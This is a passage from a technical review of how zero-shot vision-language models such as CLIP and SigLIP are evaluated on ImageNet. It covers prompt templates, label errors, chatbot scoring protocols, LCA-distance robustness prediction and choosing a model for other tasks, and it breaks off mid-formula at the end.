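ImageNet's class names come from WordNet, a dictionary. *Improving Zero Shot Generalization* (2023) points out that WordNet contains academic words, such as "gastropod", that captions rarely use. OpenAI therefore rewrote many of the names. Its list, which other projects copy in files such as *imagenet_classes.py*, has "kite (bird of prey)" to distinguish the bird from the toy. According to OpenAI's public notebook on ImageNet prompts, the team edited the names by trial and error, focusing on the classes where three CLIP models did worst on ImageNet's training images. The edits raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 by 1.5 points. So ImageNet labels helped shape the text that turns the network into a classifier, even though the network was not trained on them.

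The notebook also contains the 80 prompt templates used to obtain CLIP's published accuracy. Radford and colleagues found that class names alone worked less well, partly because the training texts were usually full sentences. Across 36 datasets, tailoring prompts to the task and averaging over several templates raised accuracy by almost five points compared with class names alone, about as much as using four times the computation.

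Seven of the 80 templates also form a standard set, which OpenCLIP lists on its *zero shot metadata* documentation page. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) used these seven to compare five vision-language models on ImageNet validation. SigLIP 2 came first and a ViT-H/14 from OpenCLIP second. The table gives SigLIP 2's accuracy with different class names and templates, and its lead over the OpenCLIP model when both used the same ones.

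| Class names and template | SigLIP 2 | Lead over OpenCLIP, in points |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet names alone | 81.1% | +0.1 |
| OpenAI's names alone | 83.5% | +0.5 |
| "itap of a {class}" ("I took a picture") | 84.5% | +0.6 |
| "a bad photo of the {class}" | 84.0% | +0.7 |
| "a photo of the large {class}" | 82.3% | −0.8 |
| "a photo of the small {class}" | 81.8% | −1.4 |
| "art of the {class}" | 81.4% | +0.2 |
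| "a {class} in a video game" | 80.0% | −2.7 |
| "a origami {class}" | 79.9% | −0.4 |
| Average of the seven templates | 85.0% | +0.6 |

OpenCLIP's model is ahead with four of the seven templates, so the order of the two best models depends on the template. Averaging beat every single template for SigLIP 2, so it is the sensible default, though not the best choice for every class. When Volkov and colleagues used the labels to pick the best template for each class, accuracy rose to 90.0%. This method needs labels, but it shows how much prompts alone can change accuracy.

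Some of that extra accuracy may come from matching wrong labels. For the class "polecat", the origami template got 84% accuracy and the next best template 52%, although ImageNet has no pictures of origami polecats. Only 32% of the images labelled "polecat" are labelled correctly. Volkov and colleagues also saw unlikely templates do well on other badly labelled classes.

The gain from good names and prompts also differs between models. Switching from bare WordNet names to OpenAI's names and averaged templates raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 from 69.8% to 77.0%, SigLIP from 78.7% to 83.0%, and OpenCLIP's model from 81.0% to 84.4%. CLIP gained the most points, but it also started with the most errors. The switch removed between 18% and 24% of errors for these three models and SigLIP 2, so OpenAI's names seem to help other developers' models nearly as much as its own.

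### Classifying without names

To separate the image encoder from the text, Volkov and colleagues also classified images without class names. They gave each validation image the most common class among its 7 to 11 nearest labelled ImageNet training images. SigLIP 2 reached 86.6% accuracy this way and CLIP 80.4%. The five models rank in the same order as with text, so names and prompts did not create the overall ranking. They did widen SigLIP 2's lead over CLIP, which is 8.0 points with text and 6.2 with reference images.

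Matching images to images takes many labelled examples to reach the accuracy that text prompts give. SigLIP 2 gets 46.6% with one reference image per class, 73.4% with 10, 82.6% with 100, 84.3% with 250 and 85.4% with 500. Good prompts therefore replace between 250 and 500 labelled images per class on ImageNet. They may replace far fewer on images that people rarely describe in words.

Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, explain this dependence mathematically. They treat zero-shot classification as two steps, from the image to the captions it might have, and from those captions to a class. They compare the result with the best possible prediction of the class directly from the image. Leaving aside errors from having limited data, they prove, under some assumptions, that

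‖η_ρ − η*‖² ≲ residual dependence + prompt bias

where η* is the direct prediction, η_ρ is the two-step one, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Residual dependence is how much the image reveals about its class that its caption leaves out. Prompt bias is how far the prompts written for each class depart from the captions that its images would really have. A low ImageNet score can therefore come from poor prompts even when the encoders are good.

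Mehta and Harchaoui used ImageNet photographs that still had their original Flickr captions. On random groups of 50 classes, they replaced the usual 18 prompt templates with captions from other images of each class. About ten captions per class were enough to beat the templates, and the benefit levelled off at about 100. For one group of classes, a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder gained almost 15 points. That model had been trained on Flickr images, so the Flickr captions may have suited it unusually well.

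Prompts written by a language model gave mixed results. On a dataset of textures, they raised top-five accuracy by nearly 20 points for two of the models. On a dataset of flowers, the single template "a photo of a {class}, a type of flower" often did better. Prompts that work well on ImageNet therefore may not work as well on other images.

### What this does to comparisons between CLIP and BLIP

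Tu and colleagues compared 89 zero-shot classifiers using each model's default prompts, or "A picture of {class}." for any model without defaults. They do not list which models got which prompts. CLIP has its own 80 templates, but BLIP's developers published no ImageNet evaluation, so BLIP was probably scored with the single sentence.

If BLIP was tested with only one prompt template, the comparison puts it at a disadvantage. Averaging over 80 templates raised CLIP's accuracy by 3.5 points compared with using one. For SigLIP 2, the best single template scored 0.5 points below the average of seven, and the worst scored 5.1 points below. These studies didn't measure the loss for BLIP, which could be smaller or larger than any of these figures.

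Prompt choice matters less for testing the ImageNet baseline than for judging BLIP. A weak prompt lowers a model's accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted images, so it can leave the correlation between them largely intact, but it may lower one more than the other. For example, a template that mentions pictures in general may do better on cartoons than one that mentions photographs. Any difference between BLIP's trend and CLIP's could therefore come partly from the prompts. Scoring both models with the same set of templates, and then again with each model's best set, would show how much.

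### Wrong labels and several objects

Each ImageNet image has one label, even if it shows several of the 1,000 classes. For example, a photograph of a space bar usually also shows a computer keyboard, and ImageNet has a class for each. A supervised classifier can learn from the training set which label such images usually have, but a zero-shot classifier is given only the class names and is marked wrong if it picks the other correct class.

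*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier estimates that about 20% of the validation labels are wrong and that 15% to 21% of the images show objects from several classes. For the paper, annotators relabelled the 31,250 validation images of 625 classes, marking every ImageNet class they could see. The 625 classes exclude most of the wildlife classes that only experts can tell apart. The annotators found exactly one class in 57.8% of the images, several in 37.9%, and none in 4.3%. The original label was invalid in 13.8% of the images, including the 4.3% with no valid label.

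The share of images with several classes is about twice the earlier estimate. That may be because the annotators looked for every class and mostly left out wild animals, which often appear alone.

Kisel and colleagues rescored 13 models, counting a prediction as correct if it matched any valid label. The table shows eight of these models. The last column covers the 1,894 images whose only valid label differs from the original.

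| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change, in points | Images with one valid label, originally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, supervised | 90.13% | 90.04% | −0.1 | 26.8% |
| EfficientNet-L2, supervised | 88.17% | 88.91% | +0.7 | 27.2% |
| EfficientNetV2-XL, supervised | 85.28% | 86.53% | +1.3 | 28.6% |
| DINOv3, with ImageNet reference images | 84.18% | 85.61% | +1.4 | 27.1% |
| SigLIP 2, giant version | 84.14% | 87.12% | +3.0 | 33.9% |
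| SigLIP 2, smaller version | 83.30% | 86.83% | +3.5 | 35.3% |
| SigLIP | 82.40% | 86.45% | +4.0 | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o, a chatbot | 76.40% | 82.36% | +6.0 | 38.3% |

Models that never used ImageNet's labels gained the most, probably because the training labels contain the same kinds of mistake as the validation labels. A supervised classifier can therefore learn a mistake and then be marked correct for repeating it. The last column supports this explanation, since the SigLIP models and GPT-4o found the correct class more often than the supervised classifiers did when the original label was wrong.

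Correcting the labels reverses the order of five of the 28 pairs of models in the table, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.64. Each of the five pairs consists of a SigLIP model and one that relied on ImageNet's labels. The top two models keep their places, and the order among the three SigLIP models doesn't change. The supervised EVA-02's lead over the best SigLIP 2 model shrinks from 6.0 points to 2.9.

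Two choices by Kisel and colleagues could have affected this result. They counted every prediction as correct on images with no valid label, which helps models previously marked wrong on those images. Leaving these images out of the new scores widens EVA-02's lead from 2.9 to 3.1 points and does not change the order. They also showed annotators 20 model predictions for each image as a reminder of the possible classes, which might have steered some labels towards the models' answers. They acknowledge this risk but argue that the reminders prevented many omissions.

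Volkov and colleagues instead kept only the roughly 73% of validation images whose labels annotators agreed on. These images are easier, so accuracies on the two sets are not directly comparable, but rankings are. SigLIP 2 fell from first to third among the five vision-language models, with 92.9% accuracy. OpenCLIP's model reached 93.2%, and RADIOv2.5, which was trained to imitate several other models, reached 93.0%. SigLIP and CLIP remained fourth and fifth.

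Cleaning can therefore also reorder vision-language models, but only those that are nearly tied. OpenCLIP's model and SigLIP 2 differ by 0.4 points, or about 130 images. The margin of error on each accuracy is about 0.3 points, so the ranking of these two models is unreliable with either set of labels.

### Chatbots and the scoring protocol

The scoring method matters even more for multimodal large language models, which are chatbots that accept images. They reply in free text, so the evaluator must match each answer to one of the 1,000 classes. Kisel and colleagues compared several ways to do this. In multiple choice, the model picks from four class names. In the closed-world test, it must pick from all 1,000. In the open-world test, it names the object freely, and a text encoder finds the closest class name.

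GPT-4o got 99.6% on a sample of 625 images in a four-way multiple-choice test with random wrong options, judged by the original labels. When the wrong options were classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one, it got 90.7%. When it chose among all 1,000 class names, it got 74.7%. Accuracy on a four-way test therefore isn't comparable to CLIP's accuracy, because CLIP always chooses among all the classes.

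Chatbots also sometimes answer with a name that is not on the list. LLaVA-OneVision did this for 26.8% of the images and InternVL3.5 for 0.9%. If such answers count as wrong, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy is 43.4% and InternVL3.5's is 64.1%. Matching each of these answers to the closest class name raises LLaVA-OneVision to 52.7% and barely changes InternVL3.5. In the open-world test, LLaVA-OneVision ranks above InternVL3.5, with 62.0% against 59.2%.

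A published ImageNet accuracy for a chatbot or for BLIP is comparable with another only if both evaluations used the same class names, prompts and method of choosing an answer. For BLIP, that method includes which of its two scores is used.

### How ImageNet gets into the training data

ImageNet influenced which web images OpenAI collected, because its class names were among the search queries. Radford and colleagues started with every word that appears at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, along with common two-word phrases and the titles of frequently searched articles. They then added the missing WordNet concepts, so every ImageNet class had its own query.

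Each query could supply up to 20,000 pairs, but the average was only 800 (400 million pairs from 500,000 queries). If all 1,000 ImageNet classes had reached the limit, they would have supplied 20 million pairs, or 5% of the data, from 0.2% of the queries. Radford and colleagues do not report the actual share. Many of the class names are ordinary words that the Wikipedia list would already have covered, so the WordNet step probably mattered most for unusual animals and objects.

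MetaCLIP, Meta's reconstruction of OpenAI's method, also built its queries from WordNet and Wikipedia. Other later datasets used ImageNet more directly. DataComp, a 2023 benchmark for choosing training data, tested filters that keep a web image if it resembles ImageNet's training images or if its caption contains an ImageNet class name. The filtered dataset with the best results, DataComp-1B, used the image filter. Data Filtering Networks, also from 2023, chooses training pairs with a CLIP-type model fine-tuned on ImageNet and other labelled datasets.

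Such filters discard many images that look nothing like ImageNet's, so they should raise accuracy on ImageNet more than on images of that kind. Consistent with this, OpenAI's models beat comparable LAION models on ImageNet but do worse at recognizing types of car. But OpenAI's data differ from LAION's in many ways, so the WordNet queries may not be the cause. A direct test would be to train the same model on two collections that differ only in whether ImageNet was used to select them, then compare the gains on ImageNet and on unrelated tasks.

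Choices made during model development also influence ImageNet accuracy. Radford and colleagues describe their collection of 27 test datasets, which includes ImageNet, as "undeniably co-adapted with the development and capabilities of CLIP". A choice made because it raised accuracy on these datasets would not necessarily help on others.

### How much of CLIP's advantage this explains

Label errors lower the ImageNet accuracy of vision-language models relative to supervised classifiers, which makes them look more robust than they are. Tuned prompts and ImageNet-like training data raise their ImageNet accuracy, and if the gain does not carry over to the shifted images, the models look less robust.

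The label effect is easier to estimate. On the corrected labels, the SigLIP models gained between 1.7 and 4.1 points more than the supervised classifiers. On ObjectNet, CLIP-RN50 was about 23 points above the line through two supervised ResNets. Adding four points to its ImageNet accuracy would raise its predicted ObjectNet accuracy from 16.5% to 19.5%, so it would still be about 20 points above the line. Weaker models may gain more from corrected labels, as the weakest chatbot gained almost 11 points, but even a ten-point gain would leave CLIP-RN50 about 15 points above the line.

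Class names explain part of CLIP's advantage on a few test sets. Taori and colleagues scored supervised ImageNet models on other datasets by grouping ImageNet classes. For a collection of YouTube clips, for example, they counted baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver as "person". CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Radford and colleagues found that giving CLIP each dataset's own class names raised its effective robustness by an average of five points over seven datasets. Most of the gain came from the YouTube clips, where accuracy rose 26.9 points, and from another set of video frames, where it rose 8.3. The gain was 2.3 points on ObjectNet and zero on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, because those four use ImageNet's own classes.

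An older experiment suggests that a classifier learns much more from ImageNet's labels than how to repeat their mistakes. Radford and colleagues fitted a new final layer to CLIP's image features using ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet and 5.8 on ImageNet-V2. On the drawings and renditions it fell, by 2.8 points for ImageNet-Sketch and 4.7 for ImageNet-R. ObjectNet accuracy dropped 3.8 points and ImageNet-A accuracy 1.9, while the two sets of video frames changed by less than a point. Fitting the new layer removed almost all of CLIP's extra effective robustness.

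CLIP remained almost as good at recognising drawings and oddly placed objects, but its higher ImageNet accuracy raised the accuracy that the supervised trend predicts for the shifted sets. On the rough ObjectNet line above, the rise from 76.2% to 85.4% on ImageNet increases the predicted accuracy by about 18 points, while the measured accuracy fell by less than four. For a strong CLIP model, much of the gap between the trends therefore reflects ImageNet-specific knowledge that supervised classifiers have and zero-shot CLIP lacks.

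That knowledge could include which of several objects ImageNet names, the errors in its labels, and the typical look of its photographs. These studies did not separate them. Scoring CLIP with and without the fitted layer on the corrected labels could help do so. If most of the 9.2 points vanished, the layer would mainly have learned how ImageNet is labelled, but if most remained, it would have learned something about ImageNet's photographs that does not help with sketches.

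Kisel and colleagues did not include OpenAI's CLIP, BLIP or the ordinary ResNets on which the supervised trend is largely based, so the estimate for CLIP-RN50 uses a correction measured on newer models. They also corrected only ImageNet's own labels. The shifted test sets have errors too, such as the natural photographs in ImageNet-R, and correcting both ImageNet and the shifted sets could move the trends in either direction.

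## Do the kinds of mistakes made on ImageNet predict better than accuracy?

When supervised classifiers and vision-language models are compared with each other, the severity of a model's mistakes on ImageNet predicts its accuracy on sketches, cartoons and unusual photographs far better than its ImageNet accuracy does. Within either group, severity usually ranks models slightly worse than accuracy does. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from telling the two groups apart, and it predicts accuracy poorly on ImageNet-V2, where that difference hardly matters.

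### Grading a mistake

Mistaking an ostrich for a flamingo is a milder error than mistaking it for a lion, but accuracy counts both the same. In *LCA-on-the-Line*, the 2024 study of 75 models, Shi and colleagues graded mistakes by lowest common ancestor (LCA) distance, which is how far one must climb the WordNet tree from the true class to reach a category that also contains the predicted class. That category might be "bird" for an ostrich mistaken for a flamingo and "vertebrate" for one mistaken for a lion.

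Some branches of WordNet have many more levels than others, so they measured the climb in information instead of counting steps:

D(y′, y) = I(y) − I(N), with I(node) = −log₂ p(node)

Here y is the true class, y′ the predicted class, N their lowest common ancestor, and p(node) the share of the 1,000 classes under a node. If m classes are under N, the formula reduces to D = log₂ m.

Suppose, for illustration, that 64 of the 1,000 classes are birds and 256 are vertebrates. The information of "ostrich" is 9.97 and that of "bird" is 3.97, so mistaking an ostrich for a flamingo, another bird, has a distance of 6. Mistaking it for a lion, which is a vertebrate but not a bird, has a distance of 8. If the prediction is "fire engine", the only shared category is the root of the tree, and the distance is 9.97, the largest possible. Each extra unit of distance means the shared category has twice as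 many classes.

LCA distance uses only the model's top prediction, so temperature does not affect it. Shi and colleagues also tried a version that weights every class by its probability, but they warn against using it to compare supervised and vision-language models because temperature affects this version.

### What the average leaves out

The reported LCA distances must be averages over only the misclassified images. The study's formula for a whole test set divides by the number of images, which suggests an average over all of them, but the results don't fit that reading. ResNet18 misclassifies 30.2% of ImageNet validation images and has an LCA distance of 6.643. If correct images counted as zero, its mistakes would have to average 6.643/0.302 = 22, more than twice the maximum. A simulation in the same study also fits an average over mistakes only, since a model with an error rate of 14.2%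 has a distance of 2.000, the maximum for its four-class tree.

Multiplying this average by the error rate gives the average over all images, which reverses the comparison between the two groups.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | LCA distance per mistake | LCA distance per image | ObjectNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 73.3% | 6.539 | 1.75 | 31.6% |
| ResNet18 | 69.8% | 6.643 | 2.01 | 27.2% |
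| CLIP-RN50x4 | 64.1% | 6.166 | 2.21 | 50.4% |
| CLIP-RN50 | 57.9% | 6.327 | 2.66 | 39.8% |

Ranking the four models by distance per mistake gives the same order as on ObjectNet. Ranking them by distance per image gives the same order as on ImageNet, which is a poor guide to ObjectNet. At least for these models, distance per mistake works only because it leaves out how many mistakes each model makes.

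Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues had already criticised this way of averaging, which comes from *Making Better Mistakes* (2019), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021). They pointed out that a model can improve its average by making more mistakes, as long as the extra ones are milder than its average mistake. For example, adding ten mistakes at a distance of 2 to ten at a distance of 8 lowers the average from 8 to 5. They found that several networks trained to respect a class tree had improved mainly in this way, making about as many severe mistakes as an ordinary network and many more mild ones. *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (2023) gives an extreme case, in which a model that mistakes every maple for an oak scores better than one whose only mistake is to call a maple a rocket.

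Karthik and colleagues recommend averaging the distance over all images, but *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) and *Hier-COS* (2025) both argue that this average mostly follows accuracy, because correct predictions count as zero. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025), which counts distance in levels of the tree, reports that a zero-shot CLIP model with 76.58% accuracy on ImageNet has an average distance of 5.46 over its mistakes but only 1.28 over all images.

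The criticism applies to CLIP-RN50. Per 100 ImageNet images, ResNet50 makes 26.7 mistakes with a total distance of about 175, and CLIP-RN50 makes 42.1 with a total of about 266. ResNet50 would match CLIP-RN50's score if it made 15.4 more mistakes with an average distance of 6.0, slightly below its current 6.5.

CLIP-RN50's mistakes still seem milder than those of an equally accurate supervised model. Within each pair in the table, the less accurate model has the larger distance. Extending the line through the two ResNets gives a distance of about 7.0 for a supervised classifier with CLIP-RN50's accuracy, while CLIP-RN50 scored 6.3. The average distance cannot show whether CLIP-RN50 avoids severe mistakes or just adds mild ones, but a count of mistakes at each distance would.

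### Results for 75 models

Across all 75 models, LCA distance on ImageNet explains 82% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, 78% on ImageNet-R, 70% on ImageNet-A and 92% on ObjectNet, far more than ImageNet accuracy does. It also ranks the models better, with a Spearman's rho between LCA distance and accuracy of 0.89 to 0.97 on these four sets (ignoring the sign, since a lower distance is better). On ImageNet-V2, however, ImageNet accuracy explains 96% of the variation and LCA distance only 34%.

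Shi and colleagues also fitted straight lines to predict each model's accuracy on the shifted sets, and the table gives the mean absolute error of those predictions. Average confidence is the model's mean confidence on the shifted images after temperature adjustment. The agreement column gives the better of two methods based on how often pairs of models agree. The last column combines the separate results for supervised and vision-language models, weighted by the number of models in each group.

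| Shifted test set | LCA distance | ImageNet accuracy | Average confidence | Agreement between models | ImageNet accuracy, one line per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.162 | 0.040 | 0.043 | 0.072 | 0.014 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.093 | 0.230 | 0.124 | 0.143 | 0.088 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.113 | 0.167 | 0.085 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.103 | 0.192 | 0.324 | 0.165 | 0.135 |
| ObjectNet | 0.048 | 0.178 | 0.127 | 0.131 | 0.060 |

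When one line is fitted to all the models, LCA distance has the lowest error on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and nearly ties with average confidence on ImageNet-R. This is impressive because, unlike confidence and agreement, LCA distance doesn't use the shifted images. However, it has the highest error on ImageNet-V2.

The result does not depend on WordNet. Shi and colleagues built another tree from each of the 75 models. They averaged the model's image features for each class and grouped the 1,000 averages into 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 clusters. They counted two classes as close if both were still in the same cluster when the clusters were small.

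| Shifted test set | Correlation with accuracy, WordNet | Mean of 75 clustered trees | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.582 | 0.815 | 0.721–0.863 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.903 | 0.773 | 0.715–0.829 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.883 | 0.712 | 0.646–0.780 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.839 | 0.662 | 0.577–0.717 |
| ObjectNet | 0.956 | 0.930 | 0.890–0.952 |

On the last four sets, every clustered tree did much better than ImageNet accuracy, whose correlations were between 0.09 and 0.52, but worse than WordNet. The method could therefore still work on a dataset without a ready-made tree, though somewhat less well.

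### Better features, or just two groups?

Shi and colleagues think a model that makes milder mistakes has learned better features. A model that recognises ostriches by their long necks and legs will sometimes confuse them with flamingos, but it should also recognise a drawing of an ostrich. One that relies on grass in the background will sometimes confuse them with lions, and it will fail on a drawing with no grass. In slides about the study, they argue that a lower distance means the model relies less on misleading cues, so its features transfer better and it generalises better.

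Shi and colleagues simulate four classes in two similar pairs. One feature places similar classes close together, while another separates all four clearly but doesn't reflect the pairs. A model trained on the first feature has a 32.9% error rate and a distance of 1.005, and a model trained on the second has a 14.2% error rate and a distance of 2.000. When the shifted data lack the second feature, the first model's error rate is 32.0% and the second's is 75.0%, which is chance. But the simulation assumes what it is meant to support, because Shi and colleagues chose which feature to remove. If they had removed the first feature instead, the model with the lower distance would have failed.

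Another explanation is that LCA distance mostly restates ImageNet accuracy, plus a fixed bonus for vision-language models. If so, it should add little to ImageNet accuracy as a predictor among vision-language models alone, or among the other models alone. Shi and colleagues' appendix gives the rank correlations needed to check this, shown here as Spearman's rho with accuracy on each shifted set.

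| Shifted test set | Supervised: ImageNet accuracy | Supervised: LCA distance | Vision-language: ImageNet accuracy | Vision-language: LCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.901 | 0.882 | 0.936 | 0.861 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.887 | 0.862 | 0.943 | 0.886 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.877 | 0.851 | 0.915 | 0.942 |
| ObjectNet | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.982 | 0.972 |

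ImageNet accuracy ranks the models better than LCA distance does in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception is ImageNet-A among vision-language models, where LCA distance ranks them better and explains more of the variation (69% against 58%). Someone choosing between several zero-shot classifiers would therefore usually gain nothing from LCA distance.

ImageNet accuracy also explains 97% of the variation in LCA distance among the supervised classifiers and 94% among the vision-language models, but only 17% when the groups are pooled, because of the bonus for vision-language models. The prediction errors are consistent with this. Predicting from ImageNet accuracy, with a separate line for each group, gives lower errors than predicting from LCA distance on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, but higher errors on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Two lines can fit the data more flexibly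 than one, so the comparison slightly favours accuracy, but anyone choosing a model already knows which group it belongs to.

The same bonus explains the failure on ImageNet-V2. LCA distance ranks CLIP-RN50 above ResNet50, which is right for ObjectNet but wrong for ImageNet-V2. Like ImageNet accuracy, LCA distance gives the same ranking for every test set, so it can't be right for both.

Better features could still be the reason for the bonus. Shi and colleagues have some evidence that class trees carry useful information. They trained new final layers for supervised networks, rewarding them for giving some probability to related classes, and averaged the weights with those of an ordinary final layer. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by 1.0 to 6.0 points, with almost no change on ImageNet. For ResNet18, it rose from 31.9% to 33.8%, but averaging only ordinary layers also raised it, to 32.7%. The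 gains are also small compared with the 20-point gap between CLIP-RN50 and ResNet50 on ImageNet-R.

They also tried adding the tree to CLIP's prompts, as in "dalmatian, which is a type of dog, which is a type of animal". This raised a CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy from 58.9% to 62.6% on ImageNet and from 39.4% to 43.1% on ObjectNet, while prompts with the wrong parent categories lowered it. However, the baseline prompt was the bare class name, and ordinary templates also improve on it by a few points.

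### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No independent group seems to have repeated the 75-model comparison, but newer work tests parts of the explanation. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) supports the idea that CLIP's features follow WordNet. By its measure, image embeddings from OpenAI's CLIP violated the hierarchy 2.95% of the time, compared with 32.9% when the classes were shuffled. The rate for an untrained network was 28.2%, so training accounts for most of the fit. These results do not show that CLIP's features follow WordNet more closely than a supervised classifier's, which must be true for Shi and colleagues' explanation to hold.

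*From What to How* suggests that the final layer matters as well as the features. When its linear classifiers relied on misleading cues more than zero-shot CLIP did, the difference came from how each classifier used the features, since both used the same CLIP image embeddings. One could test LCA distance the same way by measuring it for a CLIP model before and after fitting a final layer to ImageNet labels. If the distance rose to the level of supervised classifiers, one could infer little about the features from it.

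CLIP's features also contain background cues. *Concept Regions Matter* tested a CLIP ViT-B/16 on 33,000 images with altered backgrounds, then changed their scale, viewpoint and orientation. Changes in scale and viewpoint raised both the error rate and the share of errors due to the background, and scale had the largest effect.

WordNet may be an unreliable measure of how closely two things are related. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested 35 models on 953,862 images that combine an object with a conflicting background. Accuracy fell steadily as the distance between object and background grew on the study's main measure. When distance was counted in WordNet steps instead, accuracy fell and then rose again, for CLIP as well as the other models. Shi and colleagues' main measure uses information rather than steps, so it may avoid part of the problem.

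A more direct way to measure a model's reliance on misleading cues is to change the cues. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, did this for models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. They edited 100 labelled images so that a cue pointed to the wrong answer, for example by erasing an object but leaving its usual surroundings. They measured reliance as a model's error rate on these edits minus its error rate on a control edit that was not misleading. Among 18 models, reliance on the scene and reliance on text in the image had a rank correlation of −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.76 to 0.20). A model that resists one misleading cue may therefore not resist another, which is a problem for any single score of how transferable a model's features are.

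Their method scores each model by adding its ordinary error rate to its reliance on each cue, multiplied by how often that cue misleads on the target. The score therefore depends on both the number and the kind of mistakes, and the ranking can change with the target. In tests planned in advance on images where most questions were misleading, the method cut the chosen model's error rate from 30.4% to 18.8% on two image collections but did not help on a third. The tested models write answers instead of matching images to class names, so the result may not carry over to CLIP.

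### What the method needs

Computing a model's LCA distance requires one run over labelled ImageNet images, plus a class tree or labelled image features to build one from. It requires no images from the target dataset. The distances are enough to rank models, but predicting a model's accuracy on the target also requires a line fitted to the distances and measured target accuracies of some models.

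Shi and colleagues tested whether a low LCA distance on ImageNet predicts accuracy on new kinds of picture of the same classes, but not on different classes, such as types of tumour or aircraft. They expect the measure to discriminate poorly between models on datasets with few classes, where mistakes can differ less in severity. Changing the prompts changes a zero-shot classifier's mistakes as well as its accuracy, so its LCA distance applies only to the class names and templates used to measure it.

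## How well does ImageNet accuracy choose a model for a different task?

ImageNet accuracy is a useful but rough guide to which vision-language model will do best on a task with different classes. In a test with 35 models and 23 datasets, the five models with the highest ImageNet accuracy included on average 2.3 of the five that did best on the target task, compared with 0.7 for a random pick. Methods that also use the names of the target classes do slightly better. The accuracy lost by choosing a model this way depends on the candidates, and can exceed ten points when there are only two. In a pool of 49 models, a 2025 method gained about two points on average over choosing by ImageNet accuracy.

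### What the ImageNet baseline costs

The shifted test sets discussed so far keep ImageNet's classes and change the pictures, and LCA distance predicts accuracy only in that situation. Many users have other classes as well, such as textures, traffic signs, tissue slides or handwritten digits. On a task T, the ImageNet baseline costs them

loss(T) = maxₘ acc_T(m) − acc_T(m*)

where m runs over the candidate models and m* is the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy. The loss depends only on the chosen model and the best one, so a ranking can be badly wrong lower down and cost nothing.

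Of the two ViT-L/14 models compared earlier, OpenAI's scores higher on ImageNet than the one trained on LAION-400M, but 11.7 points lower on classifying cars. Choosing between them by ImageNet accuracy would therefore give the worse car classifier.

A larger pool usually contains a model that is strong at most tasks. In *Vision-Language Model Selection and Reuse for Downstream Adaptation*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested ways of choosing among 49 OpenCLIP models for 17 tasks. The models' ImageNet accuracies ranged from 24% to 84%. The ImageNet baseline picks the same model for every task, a ViT-H/14 with 84.4% accuracy on ImageNet. That model averaged 64.3% over the 17 tasks, and the paper's proposed method averaged 66.2%. The table covers nine of the tasks.

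| Task | ImageNet baseline | Tan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Flowers | 87.6% | 89.1% |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 86.0% | 87.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 79.6% | 81.0% |
| Textures | 67.9% | 69.1% |
| Country where a photograph was taken | 31.2% | 31.6% |
| Distance of objects, game-like scenes | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Distance of objects, computer-drawn scenes | 12.6% | 13.6% |
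| Tissue slides (two classes) | 53.3% | 50.0% |

The average gain is 0.7 points over these nine tasks, so it is 3.2 over the other eight. Three of those (food, cars and a set of everyday objects) had little room for improvement because the baseline already scored about 95% or more. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the remaining five: traffic signs, satellite photographs, facial expressions, pictures of written sentences, and video frames of human actions. The baseline scored 53.9% on traffic signs.

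The full loss from choosing by ImageNet accuracy may be larger than the 1.9-point average gain, because Tan and colleagues' method may miss the best single model on a task. They don't report that model's accuracy. On some tasks the loss hardly matters, because no candidate is usable. Both choices do about as well as random guessing on the tissue slides, where guessing gets 50%, and on the computer-drawn scenes, where it gets at least 12.5%.

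### Testing each model concept by concept

The method behind the 66.2% scores each model on thousands of concepts instead of using one ImageNet score. Tan and colleagues picked 9,055 concepts from WordNet and collected up to 75 pictures of each from ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. They run each model on these pictures once, when it joins the pool, and keep the results.

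When a user brings a new task, GPT-4 writes a description of up to 50 words for each target class. A separate text-embedding model compares these descriptions with the dictionary definitions of the 9,055 concepts and keeps the closest few for each class. The predicted score of model m on class y is

p(m,y) = Σᵥ p(m,v) · z(v,y)

where p(m,v) is the model's measured accuracy on concept v, and z(v,y) is the similarity between the two descriptions, set to zero for all but the closest concepts. Because a model that is good at one class may also wrongly assign other pictures to it, the final score mixes in the average over all the target classes Y:

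r(m,y) = 0.7 · p(m,y) + 0.3 · average of p(m,y′) over Y

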